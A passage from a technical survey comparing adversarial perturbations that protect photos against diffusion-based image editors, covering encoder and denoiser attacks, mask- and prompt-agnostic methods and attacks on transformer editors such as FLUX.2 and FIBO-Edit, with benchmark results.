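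| Encoder | 33.82 | 15.6 | 33.04 | 14.3 |
| Layer directly after the encoder | 34.54 | 16.2 | 34.05 | 14.8 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 11.8 | 33.44 | 13.5 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.37 | 14.9 | 33.61 | 13.9 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.48 | 16.2 | 33.50 | 14.8 |
| Denoiser: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 13.5 | 33.57 | 14.3 |
| Layer directly before the decoder | 33.17 | 13.4 | 33.69 | 13.3 |
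| Decoder | 34.14 | 15.1 | 34.17 | 15.1 |

For image variation, the weakest modules were the denoiser's ResNet blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers with shortcut connections. Attacking them lowered the CLIP score by 4.85 points. Attacking cross-attention did less damage than random noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suspect that the prompt dominates those layers, so changing the photo has little effect there.

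The encoder attack did surprisingly badly. Its PSNR was no lower than that of random noise, although PhotoGuard's encoder attack had beaten noise by more than four decibels. It had little effect on the CLIP score because an encoder attack leaves the prompt alone, so the output can still match it, but that doesn't explain the PSNR. The attack was probably weak, since it took 15 steps where PhotoGuard's took 200, and it had no target code. An attack on the next layer, which works directly on the encoder's output, did less than noise, which also suggests that the encoder attack was weak. So although the study is good evidence that an attacker can disturb the denoiser's features, it doesn't do much to show that the encoder is robust.

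The ranking also changed from model to model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the layer before the decoder lowered the CLIP score from 32.03 to 27.61, slightly more than attacking the ResNet blocks, which lowered it to 27.98. On InstructPix2Pix, attacking the ResNet blocks lowered the CLIP score the most, but attacking the encoder moved the picture further from the normal edit, with a PSNR of 9.9 compared with 11.9 for the ResNet blocks.

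Inpainting models were harder to attack. The best attack on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which targeted the encoder, lowered the CLIP score by only 1.36 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say this is because the output keeps the main object and the model can change only a limited region. They also suggest that attacks on the denoiser may overfit. The masks may also have made the attacks harder, since a perturbation in the area to be repainted may never reach the model. This is one reason later attacks on inpainting take the mask into account.

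### Where the damage arises

An attack on the ResNet blocks computes its loss inside the denoiser, but the perturbation first passes through the encoder. The damage may therefore arise in the encoder. Xue and colleagues argue that it does in latent diffusion models, and they offer several pieces of evidence.

They first compared the size of the perturbation before and after the encoder. With pixels and codes on a common scale, the change in the code was up to ten times as large as the change in the photo. This held for AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, on anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits. They then passed perturbed photos through the encoder and decoder, skipping the denoiser. The results had much the same flaws as the finished edits, such as blur, garish colours or traces of the target picture.

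Next they bypassed the encoder and perturbed the latent code directly, with a budget nearly ten times the one for pixels, to try to raise the denoiser's error. The noise predictions stayed reasonable. They conclude that the denoiser is robust and suggest that the random noise in its input may be the reason.

The most telling experiment changes how AdvDM computes its gradient. By the chain rule, and leaving out constant factors, that gradient is the average of

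(n̂ − n) · (∂n̂/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂x)

The first factor is the denoiser's error, the second is the denoiser's derivative, and the third carries the gradient back through the encoder to the photo. Xue and colleagues dropped the second factor, a shortcut known as score distillation sampling, which halved the memory and time needed. The attack hardly changed, which suggests that the denoiser's derivative had not been guiding it to a weak spot. At the mildest of three edit strengths, FID was 62 for clean photos, 252 with AdvDM and 243 with the shortcut. At the two higher strengths, the shortcut did slightly better than AdvDM.

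The encoder attack alone reached 342, and Mist, which adds AdvDM's loss to it, reached 347, so also attacking the denoiser made almost no difference by this measure. Human raters instead preferred a version of the shortcut that *lowers* the denoiser's error, which blurs the edit. They gave it 4.34, compared with 3.23 for the encoder attack and 3.19 for Mist. All of these perturbations still go through the encoder.

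The denoiser may still play a part despite these results, because its error enters the shortened gradient and affects the direction in which the code moves. The direct attack on the code also used only one loss, the error of the denoiser's final prediction, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues did the most damage when they targeted features inside the denoiser. The two studies are consistent if the encoder amplifies the perturbation and the choice of loss determines how the amplified change affects the picture.

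### Posterior collapse

If an attack's effect comes mostly from the encoder, the attacker may not need the rest of the model. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on this basis in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*. It uses only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters.

The encoder of a VAE gives each entry i of the code a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², which together describe a bell curve of likely values. Training balances two goals. The decoder should be able to rebuild the picture from the code, and the bell curves should stay close to a fixed standard curve. If the second goal wins, every picture gets the same curves and the code no longer carries any information about the picture. This failure is known as posterior collapse, and developers try to avoid it in training. Guo and colleagues try to cause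 it for a single photo in a finished model, by minimising

½ · Σᵢ [ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σᵢ²) ] with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the photo's bell curves with target curves with mean zero and variance v. The target is the same for every photo, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target picture.

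Guo and colleagues set v to 10⁻⁸, which is so small that the term μᵢ²/v outweighs everything else unless a mean is already very close to zero. So in practice the attack mostly pulls the whole code towards zero. It closely resembles PhotoGuard's encoder attack, but its target is an all-zero code instead of the code of a grey picture.

The posterior-collapse attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photos with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. The five prompts were an empty one, a caption of the photo, and requests for snow, sunset lighting and a watercolour style. With the snow prompt on version 1.5, the LPIPS distance between the edits with and without the attack was 0.62, compared with 0.57 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 0.51 for AdvDM. The posterior-collapse attack also came first by LPIPS and PSNR with every other prompt. By FID, it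 ranked first only for snow and last for three prompts, and by SSIM, AdvDM often did more damage.

The advantage over PhotoGuard is small, at 0.04 to 0.06 in LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap is larger between the attacks that use an encoder loss and the two that rely on the denoiser's error, AdvDM and its shortcut, which had a lower LPIPS with all five prompts. Attacking the encoder is also practical because different models often share one. Guo and colleagues note that the VAE of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5.

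### Are diffusion models without an encoder robust?

Some diffusion models have no encoder and remove noise directly from the pixels. If the encoder is the weak point, these pixel-space models should be much harder to attack. Xue and Chen, who had both worked on the score-distillation paper, tested this prediction in *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024).

They compared three latent models with three pixel-space ones. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, whose denoiser is a transformer. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, which generates a small picture and then enlarges it. The attack maximised the denoiser's error, as AdvDM does. The edits used SDEdit, the simple method of adding noise to a picture and denoising it again. These are the results at a budget of 16/255:

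| Model | Works on | FID, clean photo | FID, perturbed photo | Rise in LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent code | 44 | 225 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent code | 45 | 226 | 0.42 |
| DiT | latent code | 131 | 220 | 0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 110 | 0.05 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixels | 186 | 188 | 0.01 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixels | 85 | 86 | 0.06 |

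Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a targeted attack on the pixel-space models, and judged from the pictures that both had failed. They argue that a denoiser learns to handle random noise of every strength, so a small perturbation mixed into that noise doesn't easily fool it. In a latent model, the encoder enlarges the perturbation before the noise is added.

Halfway through a standard noise schedule of 1,000 steps, a perturbation of 16/255 is less than a twentieth as large as the typical noise in a pixel. This difference in size matters, but it can't be the full explanation, because an attacker can coordinate the perturbation across all the pixels.

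The comparison is also weak because the six models differ in training data and resolution as well as in whether they have an encoder. Stage 1 of DeepFloyd IF works on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Stage 2 takes a small version of the picture as a second input, and Xue and Chen left that input unperturbed during the attack, which may have helped the model restore the picture. Guided Diffusion is the cleanest case, and its FID rose by only one point. A later version of the work, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, extends the claim to adaptive attacks designed for pixel-space models.

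In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (AAAI 2025), Shih, Peng and colleagues present an attack that does work on pixel-space models. They first repeated the older attacks on these models and got the same negative result. Those attacks left visible marks on the photos and still did little to the edits. They then changed the loss so that the attack adds the same noise to the original and the perturbed photo, runs both through the denoiser, and pushes apart the features in the middle of the network. They treat each set of features as a bell-shaped distribution and measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which grows as the averages and spreads of the two sets diverge. The method resembles the attack on ResNet blocks by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

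They also changed the constraint. They limit how far the photo's features move in VGG, the classifier that markpainting also uses, instead of capping the change in each pixel. The attack alternates between a step that increases the damage and a step that restores the photo's appearance. In the stronger version, the optimiser changes a latent code of the photo, and a VAE decodes that code into the perturbed picture. The VAE comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, not the model under attack, and keeps the perturbation natural-looking.

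Shih and colleagues tested three small models that generate churches, cats or celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels, using 30 pictures for each. The edits used SDEdit without a text prompt. Their attack changed the edits more than older methods did and degraded the photos less. It took about 300 seconds and 24 GB of memory per picture. They acknowledge that the perturbed photos still look worse than those from attacks on latent models.

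The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shih and colleagues disprove the broad claim that pixel-space diffusion models resist adversarial perturbations, and with it the idea that denoisers are inherently robust. But they didn't attack Guided Diffusion or DeepFloyd IF, and they didn't restrict perturbations to 16/255, so Xue and Chen's measurements at that limit still hold. Removing the encoder makes an attack harder and more visible, but not impossible. The encoder was the easiest part of the latent models of that period to attack, though not the only weak one.

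It is unclear how far this carries over to current editors. FLUX.1 Kontext and similar models still compress the photo with an encoder, so attacks on the encoder's output remain possible in principle. Attacks on the denoiser's error no longer work well. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) reports that such an attack has no meaningful effect on editors whose denoiser is a transformer, even when it concentrates on the early, noisy steps, where the model takes in most of the information from the source photo.

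## Can one perturbation work when the mask, prompt and random seed are unknown?

Most of the tests so far use the same mask, prompt and seed to compute a perturbation and to judge it. The owner of a photo knows none of the three when posting it. The obvious remedy is to maximise the average damage over the settings that a stranger might choose:

maximise E over M, c, s of d( f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M, c, s), f(x ⊙ M, M, c, s) ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

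When the mask, prompt and seed are unknown, an attack can optimize one perturbation for its average effect over many combinations of them. Researchers first used this approach, known as expectation over transformation (EoT), for attacks that had to survive changes such as rotation or noise. An attack can't compute the average exactly, so it estimates it by sampling. It can draw one combination for each gradient step, or draw several and add up their gradients, which takes more computation per step.

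The linear unit from the first section roughly shows why a perturbation made for one setting fails in another. The attack moves every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, but a different prompt or seed changes the weights. If the weights are all of similar size and three quarters of them keep their sign, the other quarter now works against the attack, which leaves only half of the effect. If just half of them keep their sign, the perturbation does no more than random noise. A new mask can weaken the attack further by hiding part of the perturbation, because the attacker computed the visible part assuming the rest would be there too.

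### Unknown expressions and unknown holes

Ruiz and colleagues faced this problem with GANimation, the network that changes facial expressions. A user can choose among 80 facial movements, and the owner of the photo can't know which one the user will choose. With ε = 0.05 and 80 attack steps, an attack computed for the chosen movement disrupted 68.7% of the outputs, and one computed for a different movement disrupted 45.7%. They then tried two class-transferable attacks, which are meant to work whichever movement the user chooses. The iterative version switches to the next movement after every step and disrupted 75.6% of the outputs. The joint version adds up the loss over all movements at every step, which takes far more computation, and disrupted 53.8%.

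Oddly, the iterative attack beat the attack optimized for the right movement. The best perturbation for one movement does at least as much damage on that movement as a compromise across several, so the 80 steps for the right movement must have stopped short of the best one. Constant switching may have kept the iterative attack from getting stuck. The percentages also exaggerate the differences, because the mean squared distances were all close to 0.05, the threshold for counting an output as disrupted. They were 0.053 for a wrong movement, 0.071 for the right one and 0.075 for the iterative attack.

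An attack that makes the network return the photo unedited transfers much better. Even when Ruiz and colleagues computed it for the wrong movement, the remaining edit was less than 2% of its normal size. This may be because GANimation uses an attention map to control where it edits the photo, and an attack that empties the map for one movement could well empty it for others.

Khachaturov and colleagues designed a mask-agnostic version of markpainting for unknown holes. It starts with a pool of random rectangles of different sizes. In each round, it picks one as the hole and takes an ordinary markpainting step. Pixels hidden in one round are usually visible in others, so the perturbation gradually covers the whole picture. The pool contains only rectangles, but people often draw masks with a brush.

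### DiffusionGuard

A common misuse of diffusion inpainters is to keep a celebrity's face and have the model paint a new scene around it. Choi and colleagues assume that the owner and the stranger agree on the sensitive region, here the face, but that the stranger draws its outline differently. DiffusionGuard perturbs only this region and solves

maximise E over M of ‖ n̂(z_T, T, M, x + δ) ‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

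where T is the first and noisiest denoising step and n̂ is the noise that the denoiser predicts there. The attack makes this prediction as large as possible. Choi and colleagues chose the first step because of a quirk they had noticed. Ordinary diffusion models start with rough outlines, but inpainting models show facial details from the very first step, probably because their training rewards copying the visible part of the photo. The loss needs only one run of the denoiser, and the prompt stays empty throughout.

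The method varies the mask by tracing the outline of the face, shifting the points on it by smoothed random amounts while keeping them inside the original region, and filling in the new shape. It generates a new mask for each PGD step.

Choi and colleagues built a test set, InpaintGuardBench, to test this. It has 42 photos (32 of celebrities, five of animals and five of objects), each with ten prompts and five masks, for a total of 2,100 edits. A segmentation program drew one mask, which the attacks may use, and people drew the other four by hand. The target was Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, the perturbation budget was 16/255, and every method had 90 seconds per photo.

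With the known mask, DiffusionGuard lowered CLIP directional similarity, a measure of how well the change in the picture matches the prompt, from 24.4 to 19.0. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack lowered it to 21.2. With the handmade masks, the unprotected edits scored 24.3, DiffusionGuard 21.8 and PhotoGuard 23.3, so DiffusionGuard kept 45% of its effect and PhotoGuard 31%. Varying the masks made little difference on the known mask but clearly helped on the others. DiffusionGuard still did better when Choi and colleagues gave the older attacks the same varied masks, so mask variation explains only part of its advantage.

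A stranger might also keep more of the photo than the owner expected, which lets unperturbed pixels into the model. In a test with kept regions 26% larger on average, DiffusionGuard still interfered most with the prompt, scoring 20.7 against PhotoGuard's 22.1, where lower means more interference. But AdvDM, which perturbs the entire photo, changed the picture more, with a PSNR of 13.2 decibels against DiffusionGuard's 14.7. Keeping more of the photo also restricts what the stranger can generate. When the kept region included some dark background, the model painted a dark hallway around the man.

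The number of denoising steps the user runs made little difference to DiffusionGuard, which attacks the first step. Its score on the handmade masks stayed between 21.3 and 22.1 with 25, 40, 50 or 75 steps.

### AdvPaint

DiffusionGuard mainly protects against edits that keep the face. Someone may instead replace the person with something else, in which case only the perturbation on the background reaches the model. *AdvPaint* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for both cases.

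Its loss targets attention. In an attention layer, each position of the image code produces a query, and the layer compares this query with a set of keys. The better a key matches, the more of its associated value the position takes in. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the image. In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the prompt. AdvPaint solves

maximise Σ over layers of ( ‖Δq_cross‖² + ‖Δq_self‖² + ‖Δk_self‖² + ‖Δv_self‖² )

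where Δ is the difference between the perturbed and the clean photo, and q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. The cross-attention term is meant to break the link between the words and places in the picture, and the other terms to confuse the model about what the picture shows. Like DiffusionGuard, the attack uses only the first denoising step.

To prepare for unknown masks, AdvPaint draws a box around the main object and makes the box 20% wider and taller. It then computes one perturbation for the inside of the box with the outside hidden, and another for the outside with the inside hidden. Each perturbation should therefore work without the other.

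Jeon and colleagues tested this on 100 photos and 50 prompts with a budget of 0.06, again on Stable Diffusion's inpainting model. The table gives FID, where higher means more damage. Mist did best of the five earlier methods.

| Edit | Shape of the mask | Mist | AdvPaint, one region | AdvPaint, two regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the object | outline | 236 | 346 | 348 |
| Replace the object | box | 191 | 272 | 290 |
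| Replace the background | outline | 123 | 191 | 219 |
| Replace the background | box | 156 | 266 | 304 |

Most of the gain comes from the attention loss. Splitting the photo adds 2 to 38 points and helps most when the background changes.

Jeon and colleagues calculated these FID scores by comparing the edits with the original photos, so turning a dog into an orange raises FID even when the edit works as intended. In another test, which comes close to a control for this, they asked the model to replace the object with one of the same sort, for example a man with "a man". PhotoGuard's FID for outline masks fell from 230 to 161, so much of its earlier score probably came from the new objects. AdvPaint's fell only from 348 to 331, and its outputs showed no recognisable object.

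They also shifted masks so that some crossed the edge of the enlarged box. For replaced objects, FID was 293 with these masks and 295 with masks that stayed inside. For replaced backgrounds, it was 258 with the crossing masks and 225 with the others. The exact position of the box therefore doesn't seem critical, though this test covered only 25 photos.

### Anti-Inpainting and repeated attempts

The seed differs from the mask and the prompt in one practical respect, which is that trying another costs the user almost nothing. Someone who gets a spoiled picture can press the button again. If a protection spoils 90% of edits and the seeds act independently, twenty attempts all fail only 12% of the time. What the owner really wants is

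maximise min over M, c, s of d( f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M, c, s), f(x ⊙ M, M, c, s) )

so that even the least damaged edit is useless. A high average doesn't guarantee that.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Inpainting*, move some way towards this goal. Their attack collects features F from every block of the denoiser's U-Net. For the clean photo, it works out the average features F̄ over many starting noises, and their typical distance R from that average. It then solves

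maximise ‖ F(x + δ, M, z) − F̄ ‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At each step, the attack slightly enlarges or shrinks the mask M and draws a new starting noise z. If the features are already further from F̄ than a set multiple of R, it discards that noise and draws again, up to a fixed number of times. This focuses the steps on noises for which the protection isn't working yet.

Guo and colleagues computed the perturbations with an empty prompt, a budget of 16/255 and 800 steps, then tested them with handmade masks and real prompts. On InpaintGuardBench, their method gave a PSNR of 12.9 decibels between edits of protected and unprotected photos, compared with 14.8 for DiffusionGuard and 16.5 for PhotoGuard. A lower PSNR means the protection changed the edit more. DiffusionGuard protected photos slightly better as measured by ImageReward, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture.

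They then made each edit five times with different seeds and kept the most successful result. Anti-Inpainting's PSNR rose to 17.7 and DiffusionGuard's to 18.0, so Anti-Inpainting's lead shrank from 1.9 decibels to 0.3. DiffusionGuard was also better at preventing a recognisable face. On 100 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, however, keeping the best of twenty attempts raised Anti-Inpainting's PSNR only from 14.7 to 15.6, while DiffusionGuard's rose from 15.9 to 18.2. Redrawing the noise evidently can help, but the benchmark result suggests that a few attempts may undo much of a protection that looks strong against a single one.

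### SPIN

Instruction-based editors need no mask, so the perturbation always reaches the model whole and the main unknown is the instruction. *SPIN*, from October 2026, tackles this with a cheap forecast of the finished edit. A noisy code has the form z_t = a_t·z₀ + b_t·n, where z₀ is the finished code. Solving for z₀ and inserting the denoiser's prediction n̂ gives an estimate after a single run:

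ẑ₀ = (z_t − b_t · n̂) / a_t

The method runs the editor to an early denoising step and creates K versions of the next state by adding different random noise. It estimates the finished code from each of them and maximises

(1/K) · Σₖ [ 1 − cos( ẑ₀⁽ᵏ⁾, z_ref ) ] with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where z_ref is the finished code of the clean photo's edit and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. With K = 4, this takes 16 seconds per photo on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), compared with 311 seconds for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.

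The test used 500 pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every attack that needs an instruction got the one that came with the picture. The editing models then carried out that instruction and five unrelated ones, using seeds that the attacks hadn't used. The table shows the LPIPS distance between edits of the clean and protected pictures, so higher values mean more damage to the edit.

| Attack | SD3, known instruction | SD3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, known instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
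|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.325 | 0.301 | 0.559 | 0.549 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.395 | 0.299 | 0.509 | 0.449 |
| AdvDM | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.439 | 0.418 |
| SPIN | 0.673 | 0.570 | 0.697 | 0.554 |

SPIN does the most damage in every column, but its effect also weakens the most when the instruction changes. On InstructPix2Pix, that change shrinks its lead over the simple encoder attack from 0.138 to 0.005.

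Two vision-language models also judged whether each edit had failed, either because it didn't follow the instruction or because it looked clearly degraded. By this measure, SPIN's success rate fell only from 90% to 85% on SD3 and from 94% to 91% on InstructPix2Pix when the instructions were new. Small changes in this rate are hard to interpret, because the encoder attack's success rate on SD3 rose from 58% to 67% with the new instructions even though that attack doesn't use instructions. Presumably the new instructions were harder to carry out or made damage easier to spot.

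Averaging over several noisy states helps, but the attack still depends on the instruction. Increasing the number of states K from 1 to 4 lowered the PSNR under new instructions by 0.6 decibels on SD3 and 1.4 on InstructPix2Pix, and K = 8 brought no consistent further gain. On SD3, the gap between known and new instructions stayed at about 2.7 decibels, as expected, since all K states follow the same instruction. An attack that also sampled instructions would more closely match the expectation at the start of this section.

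### How much of the weakness depends on the other inputs?

The perturbation budgets in these tests are probably more similar than they look. AdvDM's perturbed photos have a PSNR of 32.2 decibels at Choi and colleagues' budget of 16/255, 32.5 at Jeon and colleagues' 0.06, and 33.7 at the 8/255 in *SPIN*. These similar values suggest that the first two budgets are measured on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, in which case all three allow each pixel value to change by about eight levels out of 255.

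The measures differ more, so we can compare them only roughly. DiffusionGuard lost 55% of its effect on prompt-following when the mask changed. SPIN lost a little over a quarter of its LPIPS lead over random noise when the instruction changed, assuming that random noise does equal damage under both sets of instructions. A change of mask may well be the harder case, because it can remove part of the perturbation or surround it with clean pixels. AdvPaint and Anti-Inpainting have no such figure, because neither has a comparable test on the exact mask used to compute the perturbation.

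Part of the models' weakness doesn't depend on the prompt. DiffusionGuard and Anti-Inpainting optimize their perturbations with an empty prompt and still spoil edits made with real prompts. The encoder attack is also almost as effective under new instructions.

The two editors in the *SPIN* test differ in whether damage beyond that of the encoder attack carries over to new instructions. On InstructPix2Pix, nearly all of SPIN's extra damage, measured by LPIPS, was specific to the known instruction. On SD3, whose denoiser is a transformer, the encoder attack was weak throughout, while SPIN and AdvDM kept LPIPS above 0.5 under instructions they had never used. Attacks on SD3 can therefore remain effective when the instruction changes, but only if they involve the denoiser.

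## Are current transformer-based editors more robust?

Current editors resist some older attacks, as Stable Diffusion 3 did, but they fail against attacks designed for them. Between December 2025 and November 2026, four research groups published attacks on larger transformer editors. Three interfere with the attention between the source photo and the output, and the fourth targets the vision-language model that some editors use to process the photo and the instruction.

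### How the source photo reaches the output

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, attack two of these editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. FLUX.2 is a 32-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX.1 Kontext. FIBO-Edit, from the company Bria, has 8 billion parameters. Like Kontext, both place everything in a single sequence of tokens:

[ instruction ; output ; source photo ]

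Kontext processes 512 text tokens together with 1,024 tokens for each picture. The output tokens start as pure noise. At every denoising step, the model runs the whole sequence through a stack of blocks but updates only the output tokens, so each step receives the same unaltered photo and instruction.

The early, double-stream blocks have separate weights for text and image tokens, while the later, single-stream blocks use the same weights for all tokens. In both kinds, the source tokens and the unfinished output tokens attend to each other. Kontext has 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks, FLUX.2 has 8 and 48, and FIBO-Edit has 8 and 38. FIBO-Edit also receives a structured text description of the scene and the planned edit, which a vision-language model generates from the photo and the request.

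This design has fewer weaknesses for older attacks to exploit. When a U-Net model starts from the photo's code, damage to that code carries over into the output. A transformer editor starts from noise and uses the code only as a reference, so it can still follow the instruction when the code is damaged. Transformers also lack ResNet blocks, which are often the weakest part of Stable Diffusion's denoiser. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack already takes a lot of compute on Stable Diffusion, and Grebe and colleagues consider it impractical for editors of this size.

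### How older attacks fare

PhotoGuard's encoder attack remains practical, and two studies computed it against each editor's own encoder at a budget of 12/255. Abdel Magid and colleagues used 20 real portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures, with 15 instructions for each. Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a benchmark of 300 synthetic pictures with one instruction for each. Half of the instructions change something within the scene, and the other half move the subject to a new scene. The table shows the edit success rate, the share of outputs that a vision-language model judged to carry out the request without spoiling the rest.

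| Editor | Test | Study | No attack | PhotoGuard, encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext | portraits | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Kontext | full-body pictures | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| FIBO-Edit | portraits | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| FIBO-Edit | full-body pictures | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| FIBO-Edit | same scene | Grebe and colleagues | 67.3% | 56.0% |
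| FIBO-Edit | new scene | Grebe and colleagues | 48.7% | 35.3% |
| FLUX.2 | same scene | Grebe and colleagues | 78.7% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.2 | new scene | Grebe and colleagues | 83.3% | 6.0% |

A transformer denoiser doesn't by itself protect an editor from an attack on its encoder. PhotoGuard does almost nothing to Kontext and little to FIBO-Edit, but it stops most edits by FLUX.2, the largest of the three. The studies used different pictures, instructions and judges, which may account for some of the difference. The number of attack steps doesn't explain it, because PhotoGuard had 800 steps on Kontext and only 100 on FLUX.2. The encoders may also explain part of it. FIBO-Edit's encoder comes from a video model and shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16, twice as much as Kontext's.

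The evidence on attacks that raise the denoiser's error is also mixed. *DeContext as Defense* tested a version for Kontext that first generates a clean edit and then maximises the model's error in reproducing that edit from the perturbed photo. The attack caused blur and odd lighting but left people recognisable. On CelebA-HQ photos, the similarity between the original and output faces, measured by the face-recognition network ArcFace, fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the same attack on Kontext, edit success fell from 82.0% to 52.0% on portraits and from 81.6% to 44.2% on full-body pictures. The two results are compatible, since an edit can fail while the face stays recognisable. The attack still has some effect on Kontext, though less than it had on U-Net models.

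### Lowering attention to the photo

DeContext, the attack that *DeContext as Defense* introduced in December 2025, was the first designed for editors of this kind. It grew out of a simple experiment on Kontext. When the researchers removed all attention from the output tokens to the source tokens during generation, the model painted a picture that followed the text alone. They then looked for a perturbation with the same effect. If r is the share of attention that output tokens give to source tokens, averaged over tokens and blocks, the attack solves

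maximise 1 − r with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

It uses only the noisiest denoising steps and the first 26 single-stream blocks. Each of its 800 steps draws a random instruction from a pool of 60.

The test used photos of 50 people from each of two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1. The pixel scale isn't stated, but if values run from −1 to 1, this limit is about 13 levels out of 255. With "a photo of this person", a prompt outside the prompt pool, face similarity on Kontext fell from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ and from 0.78 to 0.16 on VGGFace2. On Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor, a recomputed attack lowered face similarity from 0.62 to 0.13. The baselines didn't include PhotoGuard.

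A face detector still found a face in all of Kontext's outputs for this prompt. The attack is designed to produce a realistic picture of somebody else, so it protects a person's identity without preventing the model from painting the requested scene. It worked less well for some instructions. When the prompt asked to have the person look at a mirror, similarity fell only from 0.72 to 0.36. The attack changed little in one example that turned the photo into a mountain hike. The researchers say the text dominates such edits, so the model gives the photo little attention to begin with.

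### Making the editor copy the photo

Abdel Magid and colleagues see two problems with lowering attention to the photo. Any weight taken from the photo goes to the instruction and the output itself, and these may be enough for the model to paint the requested scene. The average r can also hide what happens to a small face. The person covers 92% of the source tokens in one portrait, but only 31% in one full-body picture, where the face covers 4.8%. An attack can therefore lower the average mainly by reducing attention to the background.

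They therefore tried the opposite. When they forced all of the output tokens' attention onto the photo in Kontext's early blocks, the model reproduced the photo instead of editing it. With a black picture as the source, it returned a black picture. Their attack, Copying as Defense, tries to cause this through the photo's pixels. For each output token, let m be the total weight on the source tokens. The attack then solves

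minimise the average of (1 − m)² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The average is computed with an empty instruction and covers output tokens, attention heads and the first ten double-stream blocks of Kontext, or the first four of FIBO-Edit. The calculation can stop after the last of these blocks, so a step on Kontext takes 0.65 seconds, compared with 1.23 for DeContext. The table shows edit success at 12/255 on the pictures described above, where PhotoGuard had almost no effect.

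| Attack | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full-body | FIBO-Edit, portraits | FIBO-Edit, full-body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Denoiser's error | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying as Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The copying attack gives the lowest edit success rate in three of the four columns. The exception is full-body pictures with FIBO-Edit, where more than half of the edits still succeed and simply raising the denoiser's error works better. These figures only weakly support the argument about small faces, because DeContext works nearly as well on full-body pictures as on portraits.

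"Copying" also overstates how much of the original image the output preserves. On Kontext's portraits, similarity to the original face fell from 0.91 to 0.33, slightly lower than with DeContext. Abdel Magid and colleagues say the result is often a lossy copy, and FIBO-Edit's failed edits can contain visible artefacts.

### Blurring attention

VETO, the attack by Grebe and colleagues, makes attention less selective. Let a_ij be the weight that output token i gives to source token j. The attack maximises the entropy

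H = − Σ a_ij · ln a_ij

together with the same sum for the attention that source tokens give to output tokens. Entropy rises as the weights become more even. An output token that would normally take in details from one part of the photo then receives a blend of many parts.

The loss also affects the total weight on the photo. If an output token gives the photo a total weight m, and q describes how it divides that weight, its part of the sum is

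m · H(q) − m · ln m

For any m up to 1, this grows with m as long as H(q) is above 1, as it is for an even split over three tokens. Like the copying attack, VETO therefore usually rewards more attention to the photo, but it doesn't preserve the differences between the photo's parts.

VETO uses an empty instruction. It also needs something in place of the unfinished output, which would normally depend on the real one. DeContext uses pure noise for this. VETO uses a noisy version of the photo's own code:

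c_t = (1 − t) · E(x + δ) + t · n

where E is the encoder, n is random noise and t is the noise level. The attack targets the first double-stream block of FLUX.2 and all eight of FIBO-Edit. Its 100 steps take about 70 seconds on FLUX.2.

On VetoBench, Grebe and colleagues compared the attacks at 4/255 on FLUX.2 and at 12/255 on FIBO-Edit. EditShield, an older encoder attack, pushes the photo's code away from the original code.

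| Attack | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene | FIBO-Edit, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 58.0% | 38.7% | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| EditShield | 26.0% | 23.3% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| DeContext | 58.7% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 29.3% |
| VETO | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

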